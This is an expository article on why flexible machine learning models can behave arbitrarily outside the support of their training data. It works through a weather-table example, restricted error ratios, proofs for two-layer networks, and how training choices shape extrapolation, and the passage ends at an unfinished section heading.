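# Why flexible models can behave arbitrarily outside their training data, and how structure limits this

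## The question and the terms it needs

A machine learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a day's weather readings, and returns an output, such as the chance of a thunderstorm. Extrapolation means using that function on inputs unlike the examples. It is hard to avoid because people rarely use a model in the same conditions that produced its data. Whether the model's outputs can be trusted on these new inputs depends on how the inputs differ from the examples and on which functions the fitting could have produced.

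*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts lightning storms from basic readings such as temperature and rainfall. The model is fit to data from cities on the west coast of the United States and then used on the east coast. The two coasts have similar temperature ranges, but temperature and rainfall are related differently. On the west coast the rainy season falls in the cold winter months, which is much less true of the east coast.

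The example fits in a small table if we treat temperature as either cold or warm and rainfall as either dry or wet. The shares of days below are invented, and they simplify the real west coast by giving it no warm, wet days.

| | Dry | Wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | west 30%, east 50% | west 30%, east 10% | 60% on both coasts |
| Warm | west 40%, east 20% | west 0%, east 20% | 40% on both coasts |
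| Total | 70% on both coasts | 30% on both coasts | |

Suppose that lightning strikes on 1% of cold, dry days, 3% of cold, wet days and 5% of warm, dry days. An analyst can get these three rates from the western data. The western data include no warm, wet days, but one in five days on the east coast is warm and wet.

### Fitting a function

Learning, in the sense that matters here, is a choice from a set of candidate functions, the function class (textbooks also say hypothesis space). The choice goes by a score for how badly each candidate does on the data. *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (2025) gives the standard score, the training error, as

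L(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + ... + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))],

where the x's are the n recorded inputs, the y's are the outputs that came with them, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for the gap between the true output and the model's. For numerical outputs the usual loss is the squared difference. The learner looks for the function in the class with the lowest training error.

In the weather table, a function is four numbers, one per cell. If the class contains every function, all four are free. A smaller class might contain only the functions that ignore temperature, which leaves two free numbers, one for dry days and one for wet. For a neural network, the class is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training usually uses gradient descent, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as a walk among possible models,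 each step going to one with a lower training error. Different weights can give the same function. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged for every input. We therefore compare functions, and the weights matter only because they determine which function the network computes.

A model with a low average error over n recorded days may still have a high error over all the days that the west coast could produce. Statistical learning theory has traditionally studied this gap, and more data helps close it. The fourth cell is a different problem, because a million more western days would leave it empty. This problem is easier to isolate if we ignore the sample and work with the distribution behind it, as though the learner had unlimited data.

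### Distributions and their supports

Write P for the distribution that produces the training inputs and Q for the one that produces the test inputs, those on which people use or check the model. In the example P is western weather and Q is eastern weather. The error of a function f on P is its average loss over everything that P can produce, weighted by probability:

R(f; P) = E_P[ℓ(y(x), f(x))],

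with y(x) for the true output at x. The error on Q is the same expression with Q in place of P. From here on, "training error" means R(f; P) and "test error" means R(f; Q).

We assume that the true function y does not depend on the coast, so a warm, wet day has the same chance of lightning wherever it occurs. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) makes the same assumption for its own setting. Without this assumption, western data might be misleading even in the cells they fill.

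The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, roughly "where there are data". The support of P is three cells of the table, and the support of Q is all four. A joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of values, and the inner cells of the table hold the two joint distributions. A marginal distribution, or marginal, is the distribution of one variable, or one group of variables, taken alone. The totals at the edges of the table hold the marginals. In this invented example, the marginals are identical on the two coasts but the joint distributions differ in every cell, so comparing the coasts one variable at a time would show no change.

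Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Three ways for an input to be new

With real-valued readings, almost every new day differs at least slightly from every recorded day. Perhaps nobody has recorded a day of exactly 6.31 degrees and 14.2 millimetres of rain, but many recorded days are close to it and P could have produced it, so it is a new point inside the support. All ID test data consists of such points, and OOD data can too. For example, a rainier city on the same coast may have the same kinds of days in different proportions.

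Being inside the support is different from lying between the training points. Under the common definition of interpolation, a new point must fall within the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this almost never happens with more than 100 dimensions, so by this definition an image classifier extrapolates even on ordinary ID test images. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most test points do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training points tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. The hull can also include empty regions, such as the middle of a ring of points. The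 support excludes them, which makes it the more useful notion here.

The warm, wet day is an unseen combination, meaning that each variable takes a familiar value but the values do not occur together in the training data. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, call this case "out-of-combination", and Simchowitz and colleagues call it "combinatorial distribution shift". Simchowitz and colleagues mention a vision system that is given familiar objects, backgrounds and lighting in a new mix, and a medical treatment whose outcome doctors know for some groups of patients and want to predict for groups that combine the same traits differently. They also use the two-by-two layout, but each cell is a block of many values, and the training data cover three blocks and leave out the fourth. Such gaps are normal when there are many variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have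 about a million combinations, so a hundred thousand examples can cover at most a tenth of them.

If no training day was hotter than 38 degrees, a 45-degree day has an out-of-range value, meaning that a single variable falls outside its range in the training data. Netanyahu and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to reach goals in one region of space and is then given a goal in another. They correctly class both out-of-range values and unseen combinations as "out-of-support", but the learner has less to work with when a value is out of range. The western data contain warm days and wet days, which the learner can try to combine for the warm, wet day, but no 45-degree day in any weather.

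Calling a test OOD doesn't specify which of these it involves. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 OOD tasks, for example by holding back every material that contains a given chemical element and training on the rest. Models did well on most of them. On one large database, a graph neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in formation energy for 85% of the held-back elements. This seems to be because, in most tasks, the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. In the tasks where models did badly, most test materials lay outside those regions, and more data or longer training helped little and sometimes hurt.

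*TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark of tables that programs compute from school mathematics problems, reports more openly than most whether its out-of-distribution (OOD) queries fall within the training range. It counts a query as in range if each main input variable lies between its training minimum and maximum, and on average 82.3% of its OOD queries are in range. The OOD queries are new mostly in their output. With at most 128 training rows, 96.2% of them have a correct answer larger than every answer in training. The range check is coarse because it tests each variable separately, so it would pass a warm, wet day even if every warm day in training was dry.

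Whether a prediction counts as interpolation or extrapolation also depends on how the input is represented. In the materials study, a model that receives only the name of each element cannot use a name absent from training. If the input instead gives the element's electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, the same element falls among chemically similar ones, and Li and colleagues regard the prediction as interpolation.

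### A guarantee that stops at the edge of the support

For new points inside the support there is an old and reassuring result, which Netanyahu and colleagues call a "folklore guarantee" and prove in a few lines. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of x under P and Q (densities, if the variables are continuous). Suppose that q(x) ≤ C · p(x) for every x, with one constant C. Write e(x) for the loss of f at x. Then

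R(f; Q) = Σ q(x) e(x) ≤ Σ C · p(x) e(x) = C · R(f; P).

If the test density is at most C times the training density everywhere, the test error is at most C times the training error. This holds for any model f, from a straight line to the most flexible network, as long as losses are never negative.

In a rainy western city, 20% of days might be cold and dry, 60% cold and wet, and 20% warm and dry. The largest ratio of a city share to its training share is 60/30, so C = 2, and the model's error in that city is at most double its training error. Theory is well developed for the case where this ratio is bounded. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) proves that kernel ridge regression, a standard way of fitting smooth functions, is close to the best possible method in this case, even without reweighting the training data to resemble the test data.

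On the east coast the guarantee fails at a single cell. The three cells with western data have ratios of at most 50/30, so the calculation still covers them, and what remains is

R(f; Q) ≤ (5/3) · R(f; P) + 0.2 · e(warm, wet).

Even a training error of exactly zero puts no limit on the last term, because P gives the warm, wet cell no weight and no C can make 0.2 ≤ C · 0 true. If one western day in a thousand were warm and wet, a finite C could satisfy the condition, but it would have to be at least 200, and a bound of 200 times the training error is seldom useful.

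Two distributions can have the same support without having a bounded ratio. For example, the ratio of two bell curves of equal width, one centred a degree higher than the other, grows without limit in the tail. The largest ratio can also grow quickly with the number of variables. If fifty independent variables each have a largest ratio of 1.2, their joint largest ratio is 1.2 to the fiftieth power, about 9,100. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies a two-sided version of this condition in causal inference, where the ratio between the distributions for treated and untreated people must stay between fixed upper and lower bounds. The paper shows that as the number of variables p grows, the average difference between the two groups' means has to shrink like 1/√p, unless the variables are strongly correlated. One-dimensional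 bell curves meet the two-sided condition only if they are identical.

### When agreement carries over

Earlier theory for nonlinear models mostly rested on this bounded ratio, as *Engression* (2023) also observes in its review of the field, and so had little to offer for the fourth cell. Dong and Ma ask instead about pairs of functions. Given a training distribution P, a test distribution Q and a function class, when must any two functions in the class that agree on P also agree on Q? They measure agreement by the root-mean-square distance,

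‖f − g‖_P = (E_P[(f(x) − g(x))²])^(1/2),

and likewise for Q. If g is the true function and f the learned model, the distance on P is the square root of the training error under squared loss, and the distance on Q is the square root of the test error. A positive answer therefore turns a good fit on the west coast into a good fit on the east coast, provided that the class contains the true function. The training procedure does not enter into it, because the condition covers every pair in the class.

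For the weather table, the answer is trivially yes if the class contains only functions that ignore temperature. Such a function has one value for all wet days, so its value for cold, wet days also fills the warm, wet cell. But no function in this class can fit the table, because it would need to give 1% for cold, dry days and 5% for warm, dry ones. At the other extreme, Dong and Ma prove that even two-layer neural networks can agree perfectly on P and differ without limit outside its support. A class between these extremes could be flexible enough to fit the three known cells but restricted enough to determine the fourth. Dong and Ma's candidate is the class of functions that add up a separate contribution from each variable.

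## Why training data leave a general function free elsewhere

In the weather table, any number can go into the warm, wet cell without changing the fit to the western data. Every sufficiently flexible function class has the same freedom, and simple algebra describes it in every case.

### Adding a term that is zero on the data

Suppose that f fits the training data, and let v be a function that equals zero at every training input. Then for any function Δ at all,

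f(x) + Δ(x) · v(x)

has the same output as f at every training input, so it also has the same training error. Wherever v is not zero, Δ can move the output to any value we like.

For the weather table, let w be 1 on warm days and 0 on cold ones, and let r be 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. The product v = w·r is 0 in the three cells with western data and 1 in the fourth. Setting Δ to 0.10 raises the predicted chance of lightning on warm, wet days by ten percentage points and leaves the other three predictions unchanged.

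Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* for functions of several bits, each either 1 or −1. In their simplest case, one bit, x_i, is always 1 in training. Then v = 1 − x_i is 0 on all the training data and 2 wherever x_i = −1, so f(x) + (1 − x_i)·Δ(x) fits the training data as well as f does, whatever Δ is. With 20 bits, half of the roughly one million inputs have x_i = −1, so 524,288 outputs are free even if the training data cover the other half completely.

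The gap can also be an unseen combination. Abbe and colleagues take the majority vote of three voters, where voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. Here v = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which is zero whenever at least one of the two votes 1. The majority function itself is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Adding Δ·v with Δ = x₃/2 gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which is right on all six combinations in the training data. When voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1, the true majority is −1, but this function returns 1 or −3, depending on voter 3.

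For real-valued inputs, v(x) can be the distance from x to the support. This distance is continuous and is zero only on the support, which by convention includes its boundary points. Any function g that matches f on the support can be written in the form f + vΔ by setting Δ = (g − f)/v everywhere else. Choosing among these functions is therefore the same as choosing Δ.

All of this assumes that the function class contains f + Δ·v. The functions that do not depend on temperature, for example, do not include w·r, so that class has no such freedom in the fourth cell.

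### The restricted error ratio

Dong and Ma measure this freedom with a single number, the restricted error ratio. For a training distribution P, a test distribution Q and a function class F, it is

τ(P, Q, F) = sup E_Q[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E_P[(f(x) − g(x))²],

where the supremum (sup), roughly the largest value, runs over all pairs f, g in F, and 0/0 counts as 0. In words, τ is the largest factor by which the squared disagreement of two models in the class can grow from the training to the test distribution. If the class contains the true function, the test error of any model in it is at most τ times its training error. With τ = 3, a training error of 0.01 guarantees a test error of at most 0.03.

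Adding functions to a class cannot lower τ, because the supremum is then over more pairs. The table below shows this for three nested classes, with western weather as P. The rainy city is the one from the previous section.

| Function class | τ for the rainy western city | τ for the east coast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant functions | 1 | 1 |
| Functions of temperature alone | 4/3 | 1 |
| All functions | 2 | infinite |

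In the middle row, 80% of the city's days are cold, compared with 60% in the training distribution, so a disagreement about cold days counts 80/60 times as much. On the east coast, the share of cold days is the same as in training, so τ stays at 1.

For the class of all bounded functions, τ is the largest ratio of test to training probability, which is the constant C of the folklore guarantee. It is at most C because the guarantee covers every non-negative loss, including (f − g)², and at least C because two functions can differ only in the cell where the ratio is largest. On the east coast, two functions that differ only on warm, wet days agree on P but disagree on Q, so τ is infinite. Dong and Ma call a model unstructured if it can be any function of the whole input, and conclude that such a model "can behave arbitrarily" outside the support.

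The HΔH-distance is an older measure of the same kind for classifiers. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. τ uses squared disagreement and a ratio instead of a difference. According to Dong and Ma, it is still unclear for which distributions and nonlinear classes the HΔH-distance is small, and it is probably large for two-layer networks whenever the supports of P and Q do not overlap.

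### The proof for two-layer networks

The class of all functions is an extreme case, but Dong and Ma's result for two-layer neural networks, mentioned in the previous section, shows that a smaller class can be just as free. A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + ...,

where w·x is the dot product and ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term is one hidden unit. The class allows any finite number of units and any weights. To keep the proof simple, Dong and Ma assume that every input x has length 1, so that all inputs lie on a sphere.

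Suppose that for some ε > 0, Q gives positive probability to the points at least ε away from the support of P. They prove that the class then contains a network that is zero on the whole support of P and whose size on Q, ‖f‖_Q, is as large as we like.

The proof starts with one unit and one point t on the sphere, at least ε from the support. Let r be the distance between t and an input x. Since both have length 1,

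r² = 2 − 2(t·x), and so t·x = 1 − r²/2.

The dot product alone therefore determines how far x is from t, which is why a single unit is enough. Consider the unit

h(x) = a · ReLU(t·x − (1 − ε²/2)).

The expression inside the ReLU equals (ε² − r²)/2. If x is at least ε from t, the expression is zero or negative and the unit outputs 0. At x = t, r is 0 and the unit outputs aε²/2.

With ε = 0.1 and a = 200,000, the unit's output at t is 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000. Every training input is at least 0.1 from t, so the unit is zero on all of them. Adding it to any two-layer network that fits the data gives another two-layer network with the same training error, but with an output at t that is 1,000 higher. The weights can be smaller than this. Because c·ReLU(z) = ReLU(c·z) for positive c, we can split the factor of 200,000 between the two layers, with about 447 in each. We can also use a thousand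 identical units with a = 200.

A single point may have probability zero under Q, so the full proof has to cover a region. Let X be the set of all points on the sphere that are at least ε from the support of P. Finitely many balls of radius ε/2, with centres in X, cover all of X. We put one unit at each centre, with a = 8/(3ε²), and add them up. An input within ε/2 of a centre gets an output from that unit of at least

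a · (ε² − ε²/4)/2 = a · 3ε²/8 = 1.

No unit is ever negative, so the sum f is at least 1 everywhere on X. On the support of P every unit is zero, because every centre is at least ε away. It follows that ‖f‖_P = 0, while E_Q[f(x)²] is at least Q(X), the probability of X under Q, which is positive by assumption. Multiplying every a by the same number k keeps f at zero on P and makes ‖f‖_Q at least k·√Q(X), which grows without limit. ∎

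The condition on ε is mild. If the support of Q contains a point outside the support of P, then Q gives positive probability to a small ball around that point, and the condition holds for small enough ε.

Without the assumption about length, a single unit is active on an entire half-space, so we can no longer use one to pick out the neighbourhood of a point. But τ is still infinite, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, by the universal approximation theorem. Some network is therefore arbitrarily close to zero on the data while being large elsewhere.

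Limiting the size of the weights and the number of units would bound how far two networks can disagree at t. It would not generally make τ finite, because the ratio is infinite for two networks that agree exactly on P and differ even slightly on Q.

### More data of the same kind

If two functions agree on the whole support of P, they make the same errors on every sample from P. Held-out tests and cross-validation therefore cannot distinguish them. A held-out test measures error on examples set aside before training, and cross-validation repeats this several times with a different part of the data set aside each time, so both use only examples from P.

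Real candidates may agree only approximately, and real outputs are noisy. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a bound for this case. Let f₁ and f₂ be two candidates for the true function whose distance on the training distribution, ‖f₁ − f₂‖_P, is at most γ. One of the two produces n training examples, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on the outputs. A test is any rule that takes the n examples and names f₁ or f₂, and it may use randomness. For every test,

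the smaller of its two probabilities of being right ≤ Φ(√n · γ / (2σ)),

where one probability is for the case that f₁ is true and the other for the case that f₂ is true. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof takes three steps.

1. The smaller of two probabilities is at most their average, so it is enough to bound the average.
2. Fix the inputs x₁, ..., xₙ. The outputs then form a point in n-dimensional space, scattered by noise around one of two centres, the predictions of f₁ and the predictions of f₂. If the centres are a distance S apart, the best rule is to name the nearer one. It fails only when the noise along the line between the centres exceeds S/2, so it is right with probability Φ(S/(2σ)).
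3. S² is the sum of (f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ))² over the n inputs, and its expected value is at most n·γ². As a function of S², the probability in step 2 is concave (it rises ever more slowly), so by Jensen's inequality its average over the inputs is at most its value at the average S². That value is at most Φ(√n·γ/(2σ)).

Aguilar and colleagues give the example of n = 200, σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.071, so that γ is about a seventh of σ. The bound is then Φ(1.004) = 0.842. No method of analysing those 200 examples can be right more than 84.2% of the time under both candidates, while tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The bound also applies to choosing between f₁ and f₂ by training error, cross-validation scores or held-out error, because an analyst computes all of these from the same n examples.

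The bound is informative only when √n·γ is not much larger than σ. With 2,000 examples instead of 200, the bound rises above 0.999 and rules out almost nothing. More data from the same support can therefore help if the candidates differ somewhere on that support. If they agree exactly on it, as two networks do when they differ only by Dong and Ma's extra unit, γ is 0 and the bound is Φ(0) = 1/2 for every n.

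Data from elsewhere are far more useful. Aguilar and colleagues also consider a strip just past the edge of the training data and show that the best test on examples from it is right with exactly the probability in step 2. If f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 there and the noise is still 0.5, four examples give S = 2 and a probability of Φ(2) = 0.977.

### The same limit in causal inference

The true function, like the fitted model, could behave arbitrarily outside the training data. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind about interventions, meaning changes to how the inputs get their values. For example, patients might choose their own dose of a drug in the training data, whereas a doctor sets it later. The output is f(x) plus noise, and hidden variables may affect both the inputs and the noise. An intervention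 leaves f unchanged, but it may produce inputs that the training distribution could not. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention support-extending.

They judge a predictor by its worst average squared error over a set of interventions. Suppose that f may be any continuous function and that the interventions reach a whole region outside the support, not just isolated points. Then for every predictor and every number c, there is a causal model that produces exactly the same training distribution and under which the predictor's worst error exceeds the best achievable one by at least c. This holds even if the training distribution determines f completely on the support. (The theorem needs a condition on the interventions, which is met if at least one of them cuts the link between the inputs and the hidden variables.)

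A smooth, sensible-looking continuation can therefore still be wrong. If we know only that the true function is continuous, it may contain the spike. In the language of causal inference, the values of f outside the support are not identifiable, meaning that the training distribution and the stated assumptions do not determine them.

Christiansen and colleagues also work out when the data determine f outside the support. Once the data determine f on the support, it is enough that any two functions in the class that agree there agree everywhere. This is the exact-agreement case of Dong and Ma's question. Weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions meet this condition, provided that a sum is zero throughout the support only when all its weights are zero. Differentiable functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support also meet it.

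A limit on slope gives a weaker, approximate guarantee. Suppose no function in the class has a slope steeper than K, and a test input lies at distance δ from the support. Two functions that agree at the nearest point of the support can each change by at most Kδ between that point and the test input, so at the test input they differ by at most 2Kδ and their squared difference is at most 4K²δ². The spike in the example above climbs to 1,000 over a distance of 0.1, so any slope limit below 10,000 excludes it. With K = 10, two such functions could differ by at most 2 at that distance. The guarantee weakens as test inputs get further from the data, and it requires knowing K, which cannot be determined from data on the support.

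### How this differs from "no free lunch"

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s sound similar. Roughly, every learning algorithm does equally well on inputs outside the training set when its performance is averaged over all possible target functions. For example, if the missing cell of a table holds either yes or no, half of the possible tables have yes there and half have no, so any way of filling it in is right for half of them.

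The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that nobody has to learn a target picked at random from all possible functions. Most of those functions look like noise, while the ones people want to learn tend to be smooth or to depend on few variables. Aguilar and colleagues accept this reply but point out that it does not apply to their own result, which needs only two candidate functions, both smooth and plausible.

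One of their pairs is the sine function and its Taylor polynomial of degree 9,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the training inputs are spread evenly between −π and π, the distance ‖f₁ − f₂‖_P is about 0.0015. With 200 examples and noise of 0.5, the bound on how often a test can be right is about 0.508, hardly better than a coin toss. The bound reaches 0.95 only with about 1.3 million examples.

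Aguilar and colleagues write that their result, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, can be overcome only with data from beyond the training region. This seems slightly too strong, because an analyst who knows that the process is periodic can discard the polynomial without new data. But periodicity is a much more specific assumption than smoothness, and the analyst has to get it from another source, because data from the training region provide little evidence for it.

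### Existence is not selection

These results all concern which functions a class contains, or what the true function might be. Dong and Ma prove that some two-layer network fits the data perfectly and is wildly wrong elsewhere, but not that training would produce that network. Their proof places a unit by hand where there are no data, and ordinary training does not favor putting one there. An infinite τ therefore means that a good fit on P guarantees nothing about Q, though a model may still do well on Q in practice.

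Any such results must then come from something other than the fit. Every trained network has some Δ, whether or not anybody chose it, and the training procedure can favour one Δ over another. Abbe and colleagues treat which Δ it favours as a separate question, and they see no reason to expect the answer to be Δ = 0.

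## How training chooses among functions that fit equally well

The architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the initial weights and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) determine Δ where the training data leave it free. "Arbitrary" in Dong and Ma's sense therefore means that the data do not set the output, not that the output is random. In several cases researchers can predict it.

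The weather table is small enough to follow the whole process. Take the model

f = a + b·w + c·r + d·w·r,

where w is 1 on warm days, r is 1 on wet days, and both are otherwise 0. This model can put any four numbers in the four cells. Suppose that we start all the coefficients at zero and run gradient descent on the squared error. Each step changes a coefficient in proportion to the errors times whatever the coefficient multiplies. For d this is w·r, which is zero on every western day, so d never moves. The others go to a = 1, b = 4 and c = 2 (in percentage points), and the prediction for a warm, wet day is 7%. If d had started at 3, it would have stayed there, and the prediction would have been 10%.

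Coding cold and dry as −1 instead of 0 leaves the data and the algorithm unchanged, and the model can still represent every table. But w·r is now 1 or −1 on western days, so training changes d. Starting from zero, gradient descent on a model of this kind goes to the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, here a = 2.25, b = 0.25, c = −0.75 and d = −1.75. This fit still gives 1%, 3% and 5% for the western cells, but it predicts 0% for warm, wet days. The choice between 0 and −1 therefore acts as an assumption about lightning, though few analysts would think of it as one.

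### Weights that the data never reach

Real networks also have weights that behave like d in the first coding. Training usually starts from random weights, and the gradient for a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If every training input is zero in some coordinate, the gradient is zero there too, and the unit's weight on that coordinate keeps its random starting value. The component of the unit's weights along any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs also stays unchanged. This is one reason two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can disagree on other inputs.

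Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences for a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and m hidden units, in which training adjusts only the first layer. The data lie exactly in a flat subspace, and ℓ of the d directions are perpendicular to it. On the data, the leftover weights multiply zeros and have no effect. Off the data they matter a good deal. With high probability over the starting weights, the slope of the output in the empty directions is at least

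√(kℓ / (2md))

at any given point of the subspace, where k is the number of hidden units that are active there. If half the units are active and half the directions are empty, the slope is at least 0.35. With 10,000 coordinates of size about 1, an input has a length of about 100. A step of length 6 could then change the output by 2 if the slope held steady, which may be enough to flip a classifier's answer.

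The slope might change along the way, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a step that provably flips the answer. They add up the leftover weights of all units that push the output down and subtract those of all units that push it up. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a step in the resulting direction raises the input to nearly every unit that pushes the output down, without raising the input to the others, and the output falls. The same direction works for every data point with a positive output, and the reverse direction works for those with a negative output. The result is an adversarial example, an input with a small change chosen to change the answer. The proof requires more than 32 times as many empty directions as hidden units, which is a strong condition.

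A step in a random direction has much less effect than an equally long step in the steepest direction. In ℓ dimensions, only about 1/√ℓ of the random step's length typically lies along the steepest direction, or about a seventieth if ℓ is 5,000.

Smaller starting weights reduce the slope in proportion. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, also reduces it by multiplying the leftover weights by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.999, they shrink to less than 1% of their original size after 5,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Attacks perpendicular to the data then needed larger changes, while attacks within the data's subspace were about as easy as before. The theory applies only loosely to ordinary images, because they lie near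 a flat subspace but not exactly in one (for the digits, 153 of the 784 directions hold 95% of the variance).

If a network's leftover weights are all zero, its output does not change when the input moves along the empty directions. This is probably right for images, because pixel noise that appears in no photograph should not change the label. In the weather table with the 0/1 coding, it means assuming that d = 0, which the western data do not support.

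### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU unit is linear except for one kink. Along a ray t·v from the origin, with t increasing, the unit computes ReLU(t·(w·v) + b). This has its kink at t = −b/(w·v), and beyond the kink it either stays at zero or grows linearly with t. A finite two-layer network is therefore exactly linear along the ray past its last kink, though that kink could be far from the origin.

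In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved how fast the line straightens for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Along each direction v, the slope of the trained network comes within ε of a constant once t is of order 1/ε. The constant depends on v and the training data. Finite networks of various depths and widths behaved similarly in experiments. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variance in their predictions along rays outside the training range, and the straightening began almost immediately beyond that range.

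A network that extrapolates in straight lines will therefore get most nonlinear targets wrong outside its training data. If it fits x² between −2 and 2 and continues with the slope of 4 that x² has at x = 2, it predicts 36 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Xu and colleagues found that networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + ..., which is not linear overall but is straight along every ray from the origin.

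For linear targets, Xu and colleagues prove that the network learns the target everywhere, given enough data from a distribution that covers every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they fixed one coordinate of the training data or kept some coordinates positive. This coverage condition is stricter than the one for ordinary linear regression, which chooses among fewer functions. Training data can also fail the condition by lacking some combinations of features, as in their example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

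ReLU produces the straight lines, and other activation functions extend the fit in other ways. Networks built on tanh, cosine or quadratic units extrapolated well when the target function resembled the activation function. With quadratic units, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target but four-layer networks did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial.

Graph neural networks show how to make use of this. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. A graph network repeatedly updates the values at each node by applying a small ordinary network to each neighbour and combining the results. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distances from a starting town by repeating the update

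distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

If the graph network combines its results by taking their minimum, the small network inside only has to learn addition, which is linear. If it takes their sum, the more common design, the small network has to reproduce the effect of the nonlinear minimum, but its outputs become nearly linear beyond the training range. Both designs can fit the training range, but when Xu and colleagues tested them on graphs with new sizes, shapes and edge lengths, only the design with the minimum extrapolated well.

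The researchers also improved predictions for bodies moving under gravity without changing the architecture, by computing the inverse-square term for each pair of bodies and supplying it as an input. This input added no information, but it meant the model had only linear functions left to learn. In both cases, the nonlinearity that made extrapolation work came from an algorithm or physical law the researchers already knew, not from the training data.

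### Drift towards a constant

A line with a non-zero slope grows without limit, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of image and text networks tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best single prediction for someone who cannot see the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. Under squared loss this solution is the average training output, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class. For the western weather it would be 0.3·1 + 0.3·3 + 0.4·5 = 3.2%, which differs from the earlier predictions for warm, wet days.

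This is compatible with the straight lines in Xu and colleagues' result, which concerns inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction. The inputs in Kang and colleagues' experiments stay about the same size but change in kind, for example from photographs to sketches or from sharp images to noisy ones.

Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets with three loss functions. For each test set, they measured how easily a simple classifier could tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions came to the constant on average. Some of the networks predict a spread as well as a mean, and the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs. A general tendency for unfamiliar inputs to produce smaller outputs would not explain this growth.

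The cause seems to lie in the later layers. After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions spanned by the features of the training inputs. Features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, the constants that each layer adds, dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that setting the signal at a late layer to exactly zero gave an output close to the optimal constant.

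Adversarial inputs are an exception, as the leftover weights would suggest. On digits altered by a standard attack, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Another exception is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted age, perhaps because rough texture had been a sign of wrinkles in training. The evidence from text is also weaker than it looks. It comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, for which Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

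By choosing the loss, a designer can choose the constant that a network's predictions drift towards as inputs become less like the training data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and naming the right one earns 1, naming a wrong one earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. Always naming the same class would then earn an average of 0.1·1 − 0.9·4 = −3.5. As images became noisier, a network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often, because its predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier's predictions drift towards the class frequencies, and it keeps naming classes.

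### The lowest-degree fit

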